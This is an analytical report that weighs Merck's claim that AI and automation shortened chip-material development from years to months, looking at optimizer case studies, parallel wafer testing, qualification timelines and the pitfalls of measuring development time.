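Merck has one publicly announced success with AI-guided experiments on a chip material, but it involves another company's software. Citrine Informatics, a US company, sells software that suggests which formulations to test. The notice for its 2024 webinar, *Introducing AI to a Semiconductor Materials R&D Function*, says that Merck's EMD Electronics "had success reformulating a photolithography resist product". In the webinar, Citrine's chief executive interviewed Vijay Narasimhan, EMD's director of R&D collaborations. The notice gives no figures for experiments, time or money saved.

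Citrine Informatics (2024) reports figures for a very similar project but doesn't name the customer. The customer had already tested 100 formulations. It then ran 200 more experiments by its traditional method and 200 that the software suggested. The customer makes formulations for photolithography, so it could be Merck, but nothing published confirms this.

Only the software's half of the experiments met all the targets at once, and it also produced the nine best of the 400 results. If the software and the traditional method were equally good, the chance of the software producing all nine would be about 1 in 560, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The test was also a real laboratory comparison with the customer's own method, which is rarer and more useful than another replay against random choice. However, this is a vendor's account of a successful sale, and companies seldom publish projects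 where their software made no difference.

More importantly for Merck's claim, the case does not show how much time the software saved. The traditional method never reached the target, so its n_ref is unknown, and Citrine has not published how many of the 200 experiments its software needed to reach it. The customer got a better formulation from the same number of experiments, which may be more valuable than getting the old one sooner but can't be converted into months saved.

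### When the gains are small

Guided search helps little when good results are common. In one of the reaction sets that MacKnight and colleagues used, 20 random experiments typically found conversions close to 100%, so no method could do noticeably better. Guided search also helps little when the laboratory can test most of the candidates anyway, because the order of testing hardly matters.

These methods also help less when a team can run very few experiments. Adesiji and colleagues found that the advantage over random choice was usually largest after 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declined. For Lam's 11 settings, that would be 110 to 220 experiments, but the expert finished after 84. A team with many settings and money for only a few dozen wafers may never reach the range in which an optimizer without prior knowledge is most useful. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues,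 measurement noise also increased the number of experiments needed, most sharply when only a narrow range of settings gave good results.

Another weakness is that most optimizers treat an experiment as a single step with a result at the end. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) points out that many real experiments have to be simplified to fit this pattern. A chemist who sees that a film is much too thin will not spend days measuring its resistivity, but a standard optimizer cannot stop an experiment partway. A benchmark that counts only completed experiments may therefore overstate how much the optimizer saves compared with such a chemist.

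Defenders of guided search can fairly reply that many tests set too strict a goal. Demir and colleagues counted experiments until the method found the single best alloy, but a materials supplier needs to quickly find something that meets the specification. Lam designed its contest around that need, setting limits for each measurement instead of asking for the best possible hole.

Still, an easier target also helps the methods that AI is compared with. If one candidate in 20 is good enough, random choice finds one quickly, and so does an experienced chemist. Kanarik and colleagues expect that, with looser limits, the late stage in which the programs outperformed their expert might disappear. The highest factor in the review, 100, has a similar explanation. In a simulated search for palladium films that conduct well and form at low temperature, 100 guided steps matched 10,000 random ones. After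 25 steps, the guided search was only twice as good as random choice, by a score that combines both goals, so a company that stopped there would not get the hundredfold saving.

For advanced chip materials, though, a good enough result can be as rare as Lam's one recipe in 33,000. Even a small reduction in the number of experiments can also be valuable if each one is slow. Cutting 14 experiments to 10 is a factor of only 1.4, but a laboratory that runs them one after another, at four weeks each, finishes 16 weeks earlier.

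## Making and testing the material, from laboratory to chip factory

Better choices reduce the number of experiments, but someone still has to run the remaining ones, and each starts with making the substance.

### The first few grams

Making a new precursor often takes several reactions in a row. After five reactions with a yield of 80% each, the chemist has about a third of the theoretical amount (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Many precursors also react with air or moisture, so chemists handle them in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet filled with inert gas, which slows the work. Software can suggest a shorter route or one that starts from chemicals already in the storeroom, which may save weeks.

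The chemist then purifies the product, usually by distilling a liquid or subliming a solid. Suppose the crude product contains 10 parts per million of iron, the target is one part per billion, and each distillation removes 90% of the remaining iron. The chemist needs four distillations. If each one also loses a tenth of the product, about 66% remains.

Few chemists would purify a first screening sample this thoroughly, and usually they are right not to. But an impurity can get a good molecule rejected. Leftover solvent, for example, can put carbon into the film. The team then records a bad score, and an optimizer such as BayBE becomes less likely to suggest similar molecules. The usual warning sign is that two batches of the same compound produce different films. Purifying one batch again and retesting it takes up a round, but that is better than abandoning a good family of compounds.

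### Thirty experiments on one wafer

Chip factories are bad places to try out many materials. They are set up to make one product at a time in high volume, as Semiconductor Digest's *Discovery of new PVD chalcogenide materials for memory applications* points out. According to an older article in the same publication, research on production machines often used up an entire 300-millimeter wafer for a single data point.

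Merck's Intermolecular unit in San Jose, California, puts many experiments on the same wafer, typically 30 and anywhere from 10 to 100, according to an Intermolecular brochure. Most of this work uses sputtering, in which ions knock atoms off a solid target and the atoms settle on the wafer as a film. The laboratory can give each isolated spot its own recipe. It can also sputter from several targets at different angles, so that the composition changes gradually across the wafer. Merck KGaA says such a gradient can include up to ten elements. If the share of one element rises from 10% to 40% across 300 millimeters, it changes by one percentage point per centimeter. Within a 2-millimeter measurement spot, the share then varies by only 0.2 points.

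The benefit is largest for films with many elements. The number of ways to divide a film among k elements in steps of 1/m is

C(m + k − 1, k − 1)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. For five elements in steps of 10%, this is C(14, 4) = 1,001. At one composition per wafer, the full set takes 1,001 wafers. At 30 per wafer, it takes 34.

Intermolecular then measures the films' composition, crystal structure and resistivity, checks how they react to heat, and builds the promising ones into simple electrical devices. One of its projects studied selectors, the switches that let current reach one memory cell without disturbing its neighbors. The brochure lists more than 5,500 experiments on three families of selector materials, which would fill about 183 wafers at 30 experiments per wafer. The test devices are between 200 nanometers and one micrometer wide, far larger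 than the smallest parts of a modern chip but small enough to show whether a switch leaks current or wears out.

Panaman described a similar workflow in May 2026, in the keynote abstract on Merck's *SEMI Strategic Materials Conference (SMC) Korea 2026* page. This workflow adds machine learning at every phase, from precursor synthesis to building the film into a device. Panaman writes that this will significantly shorten the path from discovery to device, but the abstract contains no figures.

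The brochure's headline figure of 30 is misleading for precursors. Intermolecular's reactor for atomic layer deposition runs four processes side by side on one wafer, so testing 100 sets of conditions takes 25 wafers, not the four that 30 per wafer would imply. That is still a quarter of the wafers needed when each one is used for a single process.

Intermolecular has a partial way around this. In the patent *Dielectric doping using high productivity combinatorial methods*, Ananthan, French and Phatak (2015) grow a base layer by atomic layer deposition and add other elements by sputtering. Once they know which mixture works, they develop a deposition process for it. Sputtering suits the search because a solid target of an element is usually easier to get than a new precursor that contains it. But the move to a deposition process can fail, because the best mixture may include an element for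 which nobody has a suitable precursor. The search for that precursor then starts only after the mixture has been chosen.

A sputtered film can also differ from one grown from a vapor, even if both contain the same elements in the same proportions. *Combinatorial Materials Science*, from Merck's laboratory-supplies brand Sigma-Aldrich, notes that a material's properties depend on its fine structure and on how it was made. Trends with composition often carry over, so these tests are safer for ranking mixtures than for predicting the final film's resistivity.

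### One large batch or many small ones

With room for 30 samples on a wafer, a team has to decide whether to fill it. Large batches need fewer rounds but more samples, because the model learns less from each one. The total time is

T = R(s + bm)

where R is the number of rounds, s the fixed time per round, b the number of samples in a batch and m the measuring time for each sample. The table assumes 15 working days of fixed time and half a day per sample. The numbers of samples needed are invented, but they rise with batch size, as one would expect.

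| Batch size | Samples needed | Rounds | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 310 |
| 4 | 28 | 7 | 119 |
| 30 | 90 | 3 | 90 |
| 90 | 180 | 2 | 120 |

Processing one sample at a time is by far the slowest choice, although it uses the fewest samples. The largest batch is also slower than the batch of 30, because measuring takes 45 of the 60 days in each round. A laboratory that buys a faster deposition machine but keeps its old microscope may save very little time.

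The best batch size can change within one project. Small batches are sensible when every sample is a new molecule that takes weeks to make. Once the team has picked a molecule and only needs to find the best temperature and pulse length, each sample is another region of a wafer, so large batches make more sense.

However, samples on the same wafer are not fully independent. They share every heating step after deposition, so comparing heating temperatures still requires several wafers. A contaminated wafer can also spoil 30 results at once, and none of them will stand out as wrong in the data given to the model. Putting one well-known recipe on every wafer, in more than one position, exposes most of these problems and takes up only a few spots.

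Going from single samples to batches of 30 cuts the time in this example from about 15 months to a little over four, without any AI. Intermolecular was already working this way when it received the 2015 patent. If Merck's figure of two to three years is for projects that did not use the unit, some of the time saved in the July claim could come from parallel testing.

### Robots in the laboratory

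Automated laboratories can shorten each round. A machine that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a person with a 40-hour week.

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany presented one such system in September 2026 in *Automatisiertes Labor beschleunigt Materialentwicklung*. The Energy Materials Acceleration Platform, or E-MAP, is built to investigate thousands of material variants for solar cells and other devices that handle light. According to KIT's *Materials Discovery*, E-MAP's robots mix inks, coat them onto samples and measure the films, all inside a glovebox. E-MAP makes its films from liquids, which is fairly close to how a factory applies photoresist but little help with a precursor that must be delivered as vapor.

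E-MAP is part of a larger effort at KIT, which had 21 self-driving laboratories by July 2026. In KIT's *When the Lab Conducts Its Own Research*, the biologist Ute Schepers says that developing artificial heart valves for infants would once have taken a whole doctoral thesis, and that the team can now complete "key steps in a matter of months". This resembles Merck's claim and has the same weakness, because it compares the time needed for a few steps with the time needed for a whole thesis. Schepers's group still checks the results at fixed points to make sure the system has not gone off track.

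Merck's own plans for automated synthesis are at an early stage. It has signed a memorandum of understanding with ChemLex, a Singapore company whose automated chemistry platform runs around the clock. Bailey reports in *Merck KGaA in collaboration with ChemLex to explore AI-driven chemical synthesis* that the agreement covers life science and electronics, but that the partners only intend to explore areas of cooperation, starting with a search for suitable chemistry programs. The agreement is therefore not evidence that robots already make Merck's precursors.

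### From a flat sample to a deep hole

A film that works on a small, flat sample may fail on a real wafer, most predictably in narrow holes and trenches. The precursor exposure needed rises with the square of a hole's depth-to-width ratio, so if a 0.1-second pulse is enough at a ratio of 10, a ratio of 100 needs about 10 seconds. For a film that takes 100 cycles, the longer pulses alone add about 16 minutes per wafer.

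The chipmaker may refuse to wait that long. If it shortens the pulse, the bottom of the hole stays bare. If it raises the temperature to speed up the reaction, the precursor may decompose, making the film grow too thick near the opening and close it. Neither fault is visible on a flat sample, so engineers cut through the hole and look at the cross-section under an electron microscope.

Suppliers can check for this problem early by depositing the film on special test structures. SEMI reports that Mikko Utriainen of the Finnish company Chipmetrics spoke at a 2025 conference in Korea about structures with extremely high depth-to-width ratios. His talk was about testing deposition machines, but suppliers could use the same structures to check whether a new precursor reaches the bottom. Leaving this test to the customer shortens a supplier's early development time by a few weeks on paper, but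 may cause a much longer delay later.

Full wafers bring other problems. Gas flow and temperature differ between the center and edge of a 300-millimeter wafer, and a film has to be good in both places. It must also stick to the layers around it and survive the heat of every later step. Testing a small sample with one film on bare silicon shows little about these properties.

### Larger batches, trace metals and registration

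Before a chipmaker can test a material at length, the supplier has to make more of it. Heat leaves a reaction through the surface of the vessel, and a larger vessel has less surface for each liter of liquid. If the volume rises a thousandfold and the shape stays the same, the surface per liter falls to a tenth. A reaction that stays at a steady 20 °C in a flask may therefore overheat in a reactor, which can produce new impurities and, with a compound that catches fire in air, a serious accident. Chemists often have to add the ingredients more slowly or redesign the cooling, and then check that the product is still the same.

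Checking for contamination is difficult because the limits are so low. One gram of a precursor with one part per billion of iron contains about 10 trillion iron atoms. A laboratory sample might pass this limit while the first plant batch fails because a valve, a gasket or the inside of a container contaminated it. In *Material Qualification for Yield Improvement and Cost Saving*, Vazhaeparambil traces contamination to the material itself, to handling on the way to the machine, or to the machine, and warns that inadequate testing can cost a factory millions of dollars in lost wafers. Testing every container for everything would also be expensive, so supplier and customer have to agree on how much to sample.

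A new substance may also need official clearance. In the United States, a company generally has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts commercially manufacturing a chemical that is not on the national inventory, and the review can take longer. Small amounts for research are exempt. In the European Union, a manufacturer or importer normally has to register a substance once it makes or imports one metric ton a year, a quantity that some precursors may never reach. These rules hardly affect early development, but a supplier that forgets about them until the customer places an order can lose months.

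### What qualification involves

Chipmakers test new materials so thoroughly because their factories tolerate very few faults. Making a leading chip takes more than 2,000 steps. If each step succeeded for 99.99% of chips, 82% would survive all 2,000, but at 99.9%, only 14% would.

The figure of 2,000 steps comes from *The Impact of a Potential PFAS Restriction on the Semiconductor Sector* (Tyrwhitt Jones, 2023), which also has the most detailed public estimates of how long the later stages take. The report collects the industry's views on how fast it could replace PFAS, which are fluorine compounds that persist in the environment.

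| Work | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Making and testing one leading chip | About 26 weeks |
| Factory trials and introduction of an existing substitute that needs no new equipment | 3 to 4 years |
| The same, if machines, processes or buildings must change | 3 to more than 10 years |
| Replacement that someone still has to invent | 5 to more than 25 years, with no guarantee of success |
| Approval by the chipmaker's own customers after a change in packaging materials | Starts 1 to 2 years before the change, in some cases 6 or more |

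If a fault shows up only in the finished chip, the chipmaker discovers it 26 weeks after the wafer entered the factory. That single test could take as long as all of early-stage development now does, if Merck's claim is right. Chipmakers can find many faults sooner by running only a few of the steps, but a partial run cannot show how a film affects the finished device. If the material fails, the supplier goes back to research and may have to find another molecule.

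None of the estimates gives a separate figure for scale-up, purification or the transfer to full wafers. They also concern substitutes, which is a somewhat different task from Merck's. A substitute has to fit into a process that already works, while engineers can develop a material for a new generation of chips together with the process around it. Qualifying the new material could be quicker, because there is no running production to protect, or slower, because the rest of the process is changing too.

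The study's sponsor is another reason for caution. A consortium of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade group, commissioned the study and supplied its evidence, and the consortium's members would benefit if regulators believed that replacing PFAS takes decades. The study estimated that developing and qualifying a PFAS-free material would take 15 to more than 20 years for most uses in lithography, the printing step. Bailey reports in *Fujifilm develops novel PFAS-free resist material for semiconductor manufacturing* that Fujifilm has since developed a PFAS-free photoresist for a widely used type of advanced lithography. Fujifilm worked with imec, a Belgian research center, which has found that PFAS-free resists perform about as well as conventional ones on dense test patterns. This does not refute the estimate, because chipmakers still have to qualify such resists, but inventing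 them seems to have taken less time than the industry predicted.

The chip industry's replacement of PFOS, a toxic member of the PFAS family, is better evidence than a forecast because it has been completed. The industry agreed worldwide to phase out PFOS in 2006. It announced the elimination in 2011, as Tyrwhitt Jones notes, but the last replacements took until 2016. The change therefore took five to ten years, even though most of the substitutes were chemically similar to PFOS.

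After qualification, the supplier loses much of its freedom to improve the product. A chipmaker normally wants notice of any change in raw materials, equipment or production site, and it may repeat some of its tests. Even a purer version counts as a change, because the old impurities were part of what the chipmaker approved. If Merck's figure of six weeks for a process change covers only its own work, the customer's approval would take additional time, which could easily be more than six weeks.

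Early mistakes become harder to fix after qualification. Suppose a team chooses a precursor quickly and learns during scale-up that one of its starting chemicals comes from a single unreliable factory. The team can switch suppliers in a few weeks before qualification, but afterward the switch may require new wafers, new measurements and the customer's consent.

### Where the work piles up

When one stage gets faster, work can pile up at the next. If a laboratory's software starts to propose 15 good candidates a month and the laboratory can test only ten, 60 will be waiting for tests after a year.

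There is some evidence of this across science. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science*. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. The scientists surveyed save almost seven hours a week with AI on average, but 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of those hours checking the AI's output.

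These are the opinions of scientists in many fields, and none of the published figures is specific to chip materials. The researchers recruited them through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, as Hall points out. A backlog can also grow for other reasons, such as a smaller laboratory budget. Still, Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for research policy, even though Google has a commercial reason to emphasize the ideas themselves.

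In the paid article where it concedes the same shift, Merck also lists technology transfer, quality assurance and supply chains among the lagging areas. Merck adds that projects can stall at the boundaries between disciplines even when each department gets good results, and says it now concentrates its efforts there. This priority is reasonable because most of the failures described above happen when one group hands a material to another.

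A longer backlog of untested candidates does little harm if the software ranks them well, because those left in it are mostly the worst. If the ranking is poor, good candidates are left there too, and the laboratory would find this out only by occasionally testing low-ranked ones.

Chipmakers will not test more materials just because suppliers offer more. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *PFAS-Containing Surfactants Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) estimates that each chipmaker would spend about $10.8 million qualifying replacements for one class of additives. Each supplier would spend at least $11.25 million on engineering, but spread over 15 years, or $750,000 a year. These figures come from the same lobbying effort and may be high, but even at a tenth of the cost, a chipmaker would qualify only a few materials for each step. If Merck's tools find five good candidates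 in the time it once took to find one, the customer will probably still put only one or two through full qualification. Merck would then gain mainly by offering a better material, which may be worth more to it than offering the same one a year earlier.

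## How to tell whether development time has fallen

A company that wanted to prove a claim like Merck's could give AI tools to ten of twenty new projects, chosen at random, and compare how long the two groups took to produce a sample for a chipmaker to test. Few companies would do this, because a customer waiting for a material won't accept a slower project for the sake of an experiment. Companies usually compare recent projects with older ones instead. That can go wrong in several ways, most of which make the new tools look better than they are.

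| What a fair comparison needs | What Merck has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Fixed start and end dates | No dates and no definition of "early-stage" |
| Comparable older projects | A range of two to three years, but not the projects or materials behind it |
| A count of failed and unfinished projects | Nothing |
| The same specification | No material and no target |
| Separate figures for AI and automation | Descriptions of both, but no estimate of the time either one saves |
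| Team sizes | Nothing |

The paywalled part of the article by Kuo may fill some of these gaps.

### Setting the clock

In a hypothetical project, a supplier and a chipmaker start talking in January 2025 and sign an agreement on a target in May. Chemists begin the synthesis in July. A film first meets the target in November, a second batch confirms the result in March 2026, and the supplier ships a sample in May 2026.

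This project took 16 months from the first conversation to the shipment, but four months from the first synthesis to the first good film. The choice of dates alone changes the measured development time by a factor of four, which is the lower end of the speedup that Merck claims.

Development time is best measured from the date the target is signed to the date of shipment, because the customer has a record of both and can contradict the supplier. The first good film is a poor end point, since one good result may be luck. If the two companies change the target, they should record the date of the change so that nobody can reset the start date unnoticed.

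### Choosing the older projects

"Two to three years" could be an average, a typical range or somebody's recollection, and "a few months" could describe one unusually good project. If ten older projects took 9, 14, 18, 22, 26, 30, 34, 38, 42 and 47 months (again invented), their average would be 28 months, within Merck's range, but the fastest would have taken nine. A company that compared its best new project with its average old one could therefore report a threefold speedup even if nothing had changed.

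A recent start date causes a similar error that is harder to spot. If all ten projects had begun on the day a new tool arrived, and the tool had no effect, three of them would be finished after 18 months, with an average duration of just under 14 months. Development time would seem to have halved because the average would leave out the seven projects still running.

This could easily affect Merck's figure. Merck released BayBE 31 months before the July claim, so a project that started on the release date and took the full three years would not have ended by then. Merck had used BayBE internally before the release, so some projects have a longer history, but the date Elvis came into use is not public.

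The remedy is to measure what share of all projects started at least a year ago reached a sample within 12 months. In the invented list, that share is one in ten. A share of six in ten with the new tools would be hard to explain without faster development. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and their standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, would work here too. It counts an unfinished project among those still running for as long as anyone has observed it, instead of leaving it out.

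The mix of projects also affects average development time. Suppose a new precursor takes 36 months and a reformulated slurry takes eight. A company with eight precursor projects and two slurry projects averages 30.4 months. With two precursors and eight slurries, it averages 13.6 months, though neither kind of work has become faster. A fair comparison therefore uses projects of the same kind, such as precursors with precursors or new molecules with new molecules.

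### Counting the failures

Projects that end without a usable material also take up time, and averages often leave them out. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Older projects | Projects with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 7, after 28 months each | 4, after 6 months each |
| Failures | 3, after 12 months each | 6, after 9 months each |
| Average duration of a success | 28 months | 6 months |
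| Total project time per success | 33 months | 19.5 months |

Development has become almost five times as fast counting only the successful projects, but about 1.7 times as fast counting the failures too. That would still be a real gain, since the company would spend about 40% less project time per usable material. The tools can even help by making projects fail earlier, because a team that learns after nine months that a family of molecules will not work can move on to another.

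A sample that the chipmaker rejects should also count as a failure, or at least any further work on the material should be added to the project's development time. Otherwise a supplier can shorten early development by sending out weaker candidates and letting the chipmaker find the faults. The share of samples that pass the chipmaker's first round of tests would show whether this is happening.

### Keeping the target the same

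A small change in the target can make a search much easier. If the scores of candidate films follow a normal distribution with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, about 2.3% of them reach 80 and 6.7% reach 75. Lowering the target from 80 to 75 therefore nearly triples the share of candidates that meet it.

Development can appear faster because the task became easier, even if nobody cheated. A customer may drop a requirement because another part of the process has improved, or a team may choose an easier molecule for its first project with a new tool. The best safeguard is to test the final sample against the original specification and list every requirement relaxed since then. Targets can also become stricter with each generation of chips, and a simple comparison with older projects would then understate the improvement.

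### Fewer rounds and shorter rounds

The table shows how long a project of 24 five-week rounds would take if the team halved the number of rounds, shortened each round to a week, or did both. The figures are illustrative, not Merck's.

| | Five-week rounds | One-week rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 24 rounds | 120 weeks | 24 weeks |
| 12 rounds | 60 weeks | 12 weeks |

Halving the number of rounds leaves 60 weeks, or almost 14 months, which is a big improvement but not "a few months". BayBE is advertised as cutting experiments by at least half, which would get a project this far if it held for chip materials and each round contained the same number of samples. Shortening the remaining rounds to one week each would bring the total down to 12 weeks. Halving the experiments is not enough to turn years into months, so Merck must either have shortened its rounds as well or cut their number far more than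 the published tests of BayBE suggest.

The table also shows that the number of weeks AI saves depends on how long each round takes. Software that halves the number of rounds saves 60 weeks in a laboratory with five-week rounds, but only 12 in one that has already cut its rounds to one week. It halves the work in both cases, so a factor describes its contribution better than a number of weeks. The full improvement, from 120 weeks to 12, is tenfold. Fewer rounds contribute a factor of two, and shorter rounds, which come mostly from automation and parallel testing, contribute a factor of five.

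A company can separate the two effects by having its engineers and its software each choose a set of experiments to run on the same machines. Citrine's customer did something close to this when it ran 200 experiments chosen each way, although it did not report the time saved. Merck has all the equipment for such a test at Intermolecular.

Extra staff can shorten development just as a good tool can. Four people who work for 30 months use 120 person-months. If 12 people finish a similar project in six months, they use 72. Development time falls by 80%, but labor falls by only 40%. Pilot projects for new software also tend to get the keenest chemists and the first free slot on the deposition machine. Other projects then wait longer, and a figure for the pilot alone would leave out that delay.

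### The whole path to production

For a chipmaker, the early stage is only part of the wait. Take a material that needs seven years to reach production, 2.5 of them in early development. Cutting the early stage to half a year shortens the whole path from seven years to five, or by about 29%. The general formula is

S = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

where S is the speedup of the whole path, p is the early stage's share of the original time and s is the speedup of that stage. With p = 2.5/7 and s = 5, S is 1.4. Even if early development took no time at all, 4.5 years would remain and the saving would be 36%.

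Choosing a candidate too hastily can use up much of the time saved. If the candidate fails after a year of the chipmaker's tests and the supplier needs another six months to find a replacement, 18 months of the two years saved are lost.

Saving two years is still useful because new generations of leading chips arrive every two to three years. A supplier that is two years late may find that a competitor's material is already part of the process.

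### A chemical process in 31 days

In November 2026, Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one reported an even faster project. According to *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* (2026), they invented and confirmed a new process "near-autonomously". The process joins two common chemical building blocks in a single vessel to make structures of the kind found in drugs. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* gives the time as "just 31 days". The companies combined Google's language model Gemini 4 with Maria, Molecule.one's AI platform, which controls a robotic laboratory.

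Unlike Merck's claim, this one comes with dates. A Ukrainian news report, *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті, вказує шлях до «інопланетної науки»* (roughly, "New AI-based discovery in chemistry points the way to 'alien science'"; Сизов, 2026), gives the sequence:

- On October 2, the companies asked the AI for new ideas and gave it some guidance, much as a professor advises a graduate student. Three days later, it had an idea and a detailed plan.
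- On October 12, Maria took 30 minutes to lay out 384 experiments, and human chemists adjusted the plans.
- The robots ran the experiments two days later, and Maria finished analyzing them after another six days. The key step, the removal of a nitrogen atom, had not worked as planned.
- The chemists ran tests of their own and found that two ingredients in nearly all the experiments were incompatible. Neither they nor the AI had noticed this beforehand. One experiment without the troublesome ingredient had succeeded.
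- After more work by hand, the chemists told the AI to replace that ingredient. The next automated set succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts.
- By November 1, the results showed that the process worked with a wide range of starting chemicals.

The first round took eight days from layout to analysis, and very little of that was machine time. Molecule.one advertises a capacity of 12,000 experiments a week in *Research Partnerships*, and at that rate 384 experiments take about five and a half hours. Planning, analysis and the chemists' own tests took up most of the month. Piotr Byrski, the company's chief executive, told TechCrunch that automating one part of a laboratory often just exposes a bottleneck next to it, so the company built its laboratory around AI from the start. The 31 days do not include the years it spent building that laboratory.

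The project makes Merck's "few months" more believable, because it shows that a team can go from an open question to a working reaction in a month when its rounds are short. But the robots work with millionths of a liter, and it takes much more work to get from a reaction at that scale to a purified precursor that forms an even film in a deep hole. The AI could also choose its own problem and had no specification to meet, while Merck's chemists have to solve the customer's problem. Nobody ran the same project without AI, so we know that it took 31 days but not how much time the AI saved.

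An earlier project in the same laboratory shows how much the end point matters. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to improve a reaction important in making certain drugs, and took three months from the initial idea to a finished preprint, according to Jastrzebski's *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* (2026). The newer project took about 60 days, counted to the announcement on November 30, when its preprint was ready. That is an improvement of one and a half times. Counting only the 31 days to the experimental results would make it look like a threefold improvement within half a year.

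*The race to build the AI scientist*, an article in the Polish business outlet XYZ, makes a much bolder comparison for the earlier project. It calculates that the "AI chemist" completed more than 10,000 experiments in three months, as many as a person doing three reactions a day without a day off would finish in a decade. The arithmetic is correct (3 × 365 × 10 = 10,950), but no chemist would attempt the problem by running 10,000 reactions. A chemist who picked 300 promising ones would finish in 100 days at the same rate, not much more than three months. It is unknown whether 300 would have been enough, so the system may have saved ten years or almost no time. Merck's "two to three years" is a better baseline because it refers to the time taken to develop a material, rather than the time needed to repeat a robot's experiments by hand.

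### An agreement and a disowned paper

Many announcements about AI in materials research contain no results. In November 2026, DuPont, a US chemical company, announced an agreement with Microsoft and NobleAI, which makes machine-learning software for chemistry. The summary of *DuPont Announces Collaboration with Microsoft and NobleAI* promises wider access to tools that help DuPont's scientists and engineers "innovate faster", but gives no figure for how much faster. DuPont had also spun off its electronics business a year earlier, so the agreement may have little to do with chip materials. The agreement is evidence that a large company expects the tools to be useful enough to pay for, but it cannot show that they save time, because the work has hardly begun. The same applies to every agreement of this kind, including Merck's with ChemLex.

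A claim can also include many numbers but have no reliable data behind them. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described 1,018 scientists at an unnamed US company that had supposedly given its research teams an AI tool for materials discovery in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the number of new product prototypes rose by 17%. Well-known economists praised the paper, and newspapers reported it widely.

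In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It did not explain publicly what was wrong, citing student privacy.

On paper, this was almost the ideal study described at the start of this section, with random assignment, a large sample and outcomes that ranged from discoveries to prototypes. It would have passed most of the tests in the table above, but there was no company that anyone could ask about the results. Merck is a real and well-known company, but its claim comes without a study. A precise percentage is as easy to invent as a vague one, so if Merck does publish figures, an outside auditor or a customer should be able to compare them with the project records.

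The episode also removed what had looked like the best evidence that AI speeds up materials research inside a company, so articles that still cite the 44% figure do not support Merck's claim.

### Merck's results for 2026

If faster development had already benefited the business, we might expect Merck to mention it to investors. Merck KGaA's *2025 Annual Report* shows that sales in Semiconductor Solutions, the unit that sells chip materials and the equipment to deliver them, fell by 1.4% in 2025, excluding the effects of exchange rates and of buying or selling businesses. The unit's sales in the second quarter of 2026 were €684 million, up 17.3% on the same basis.

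Merck KGaA (2026) attributes this to demand for AI chips, which have more complex structures and need more material per wafer. The electronics business's operating profit, before depreciation and certain exceptional items, rose by 87.5% organically to €244 million. Much of that increase reflects one-time effects in the same quarter of 2025. Cost control and higher sales also contributed, but Merck does not link the cost control to research.

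In the same press release, published two weeks after the July claim, Merck reports no chip material that reached customers sooner and no savings from shorter development. It names new life science products, including a virus filter and a range of solvents made from renewable raw materials. The electronics news is a €20 million site in France for tools that measure and inspect chips.

The results for the quarters before and after add little. In May, before the claim, Merck KGaA (2026) listed semiconductor materials among the reasons for a solid first quarter. The summary of *Merck Delivers Solid Q3 2026 Results* again lists Semiconductor Solutions as one of the three units behind the company's growth.

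This doesn't count against Merck, because a material that left early development in spring 2026 would still need scale-up and qualification. On the seven-year path above, these take 4.5 years, so the first large sales would come in late 2030. The growth in 2026 therefore comes from materials that Merck developed years ago, by whatever methods it used then, and not from projects that the new tools have only just completed.

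Merck doesn't credit the tools with a product in its later statements either, not even the molybdenum precursor from the new Korean plant. In its paid article from November, Merck cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive, while the share of companies able to show an effect on earnings had not changed from the year before. Merck uses the survey to argue that individual AI tools are not enough without good data and connected processes. The survey is also a reason to be cautious about Merck's own claim, since people can sincerely believe that their work has sped up when their company's results don't show it.

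The number of new materials that Merck sends to chipmakers each year would be an earlier sign than sales. If early development takes a fifth of the time and the research staff is about the same size, that number should rise noticeably by 2027, unless Merck is using the time saved to develop better materials rather than more of them.

### The case for the claim and the case for doubt

Merck could cut development from years to months through ordinary savings at several steps, because those savings multiply. As a hypothetical example, simulations might let chemists skip half the rounds, an optimizer might cut the remaining rounds by a third, and parallel testing might halve the length of each round. Development would then be 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 times faster, taking five months instead of 30.

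Merck also has the means to achieve such reductions, including BayBE, an AI co-scientist with real users, parallel testing at Intermolecular, and an archive of past experiments that a new competitor could not easily match. It may have left out details for an innocent reason, because a supplier that develops a material with a chipmaker is often not allowed to reveal what the material is or who wants it.

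However, multiplying the factors also compounds any overestimates in them. If each of the three factors is 20% smaller, the total falls from 6 to about 3.1, and the 30 months become almost ten. The factors may also overlap. An optimizer saves many experiments when most candidates are bad, but it saves fewer if a simulation has already removed the worst ones.

The main reason to doubt the claim is that nobody outside Merck can check it. Merck doesn't name a material, give a baseline or say how many projects the claim covers. It sells materials to chipmakers and would like them to believe that it can respond quickly, and the claim appeared in a trade publication they read. Merck has not necessarily exaggerated, but it has much more reason to mention its best project than its others.

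Confidentiality explains why Merck doesn't name the material, but not why it gives no baseline or project count. Merck could publish the number of projects and their median time from signed target to shipped sample, before and after it introduced the tools, without identifying any customer.
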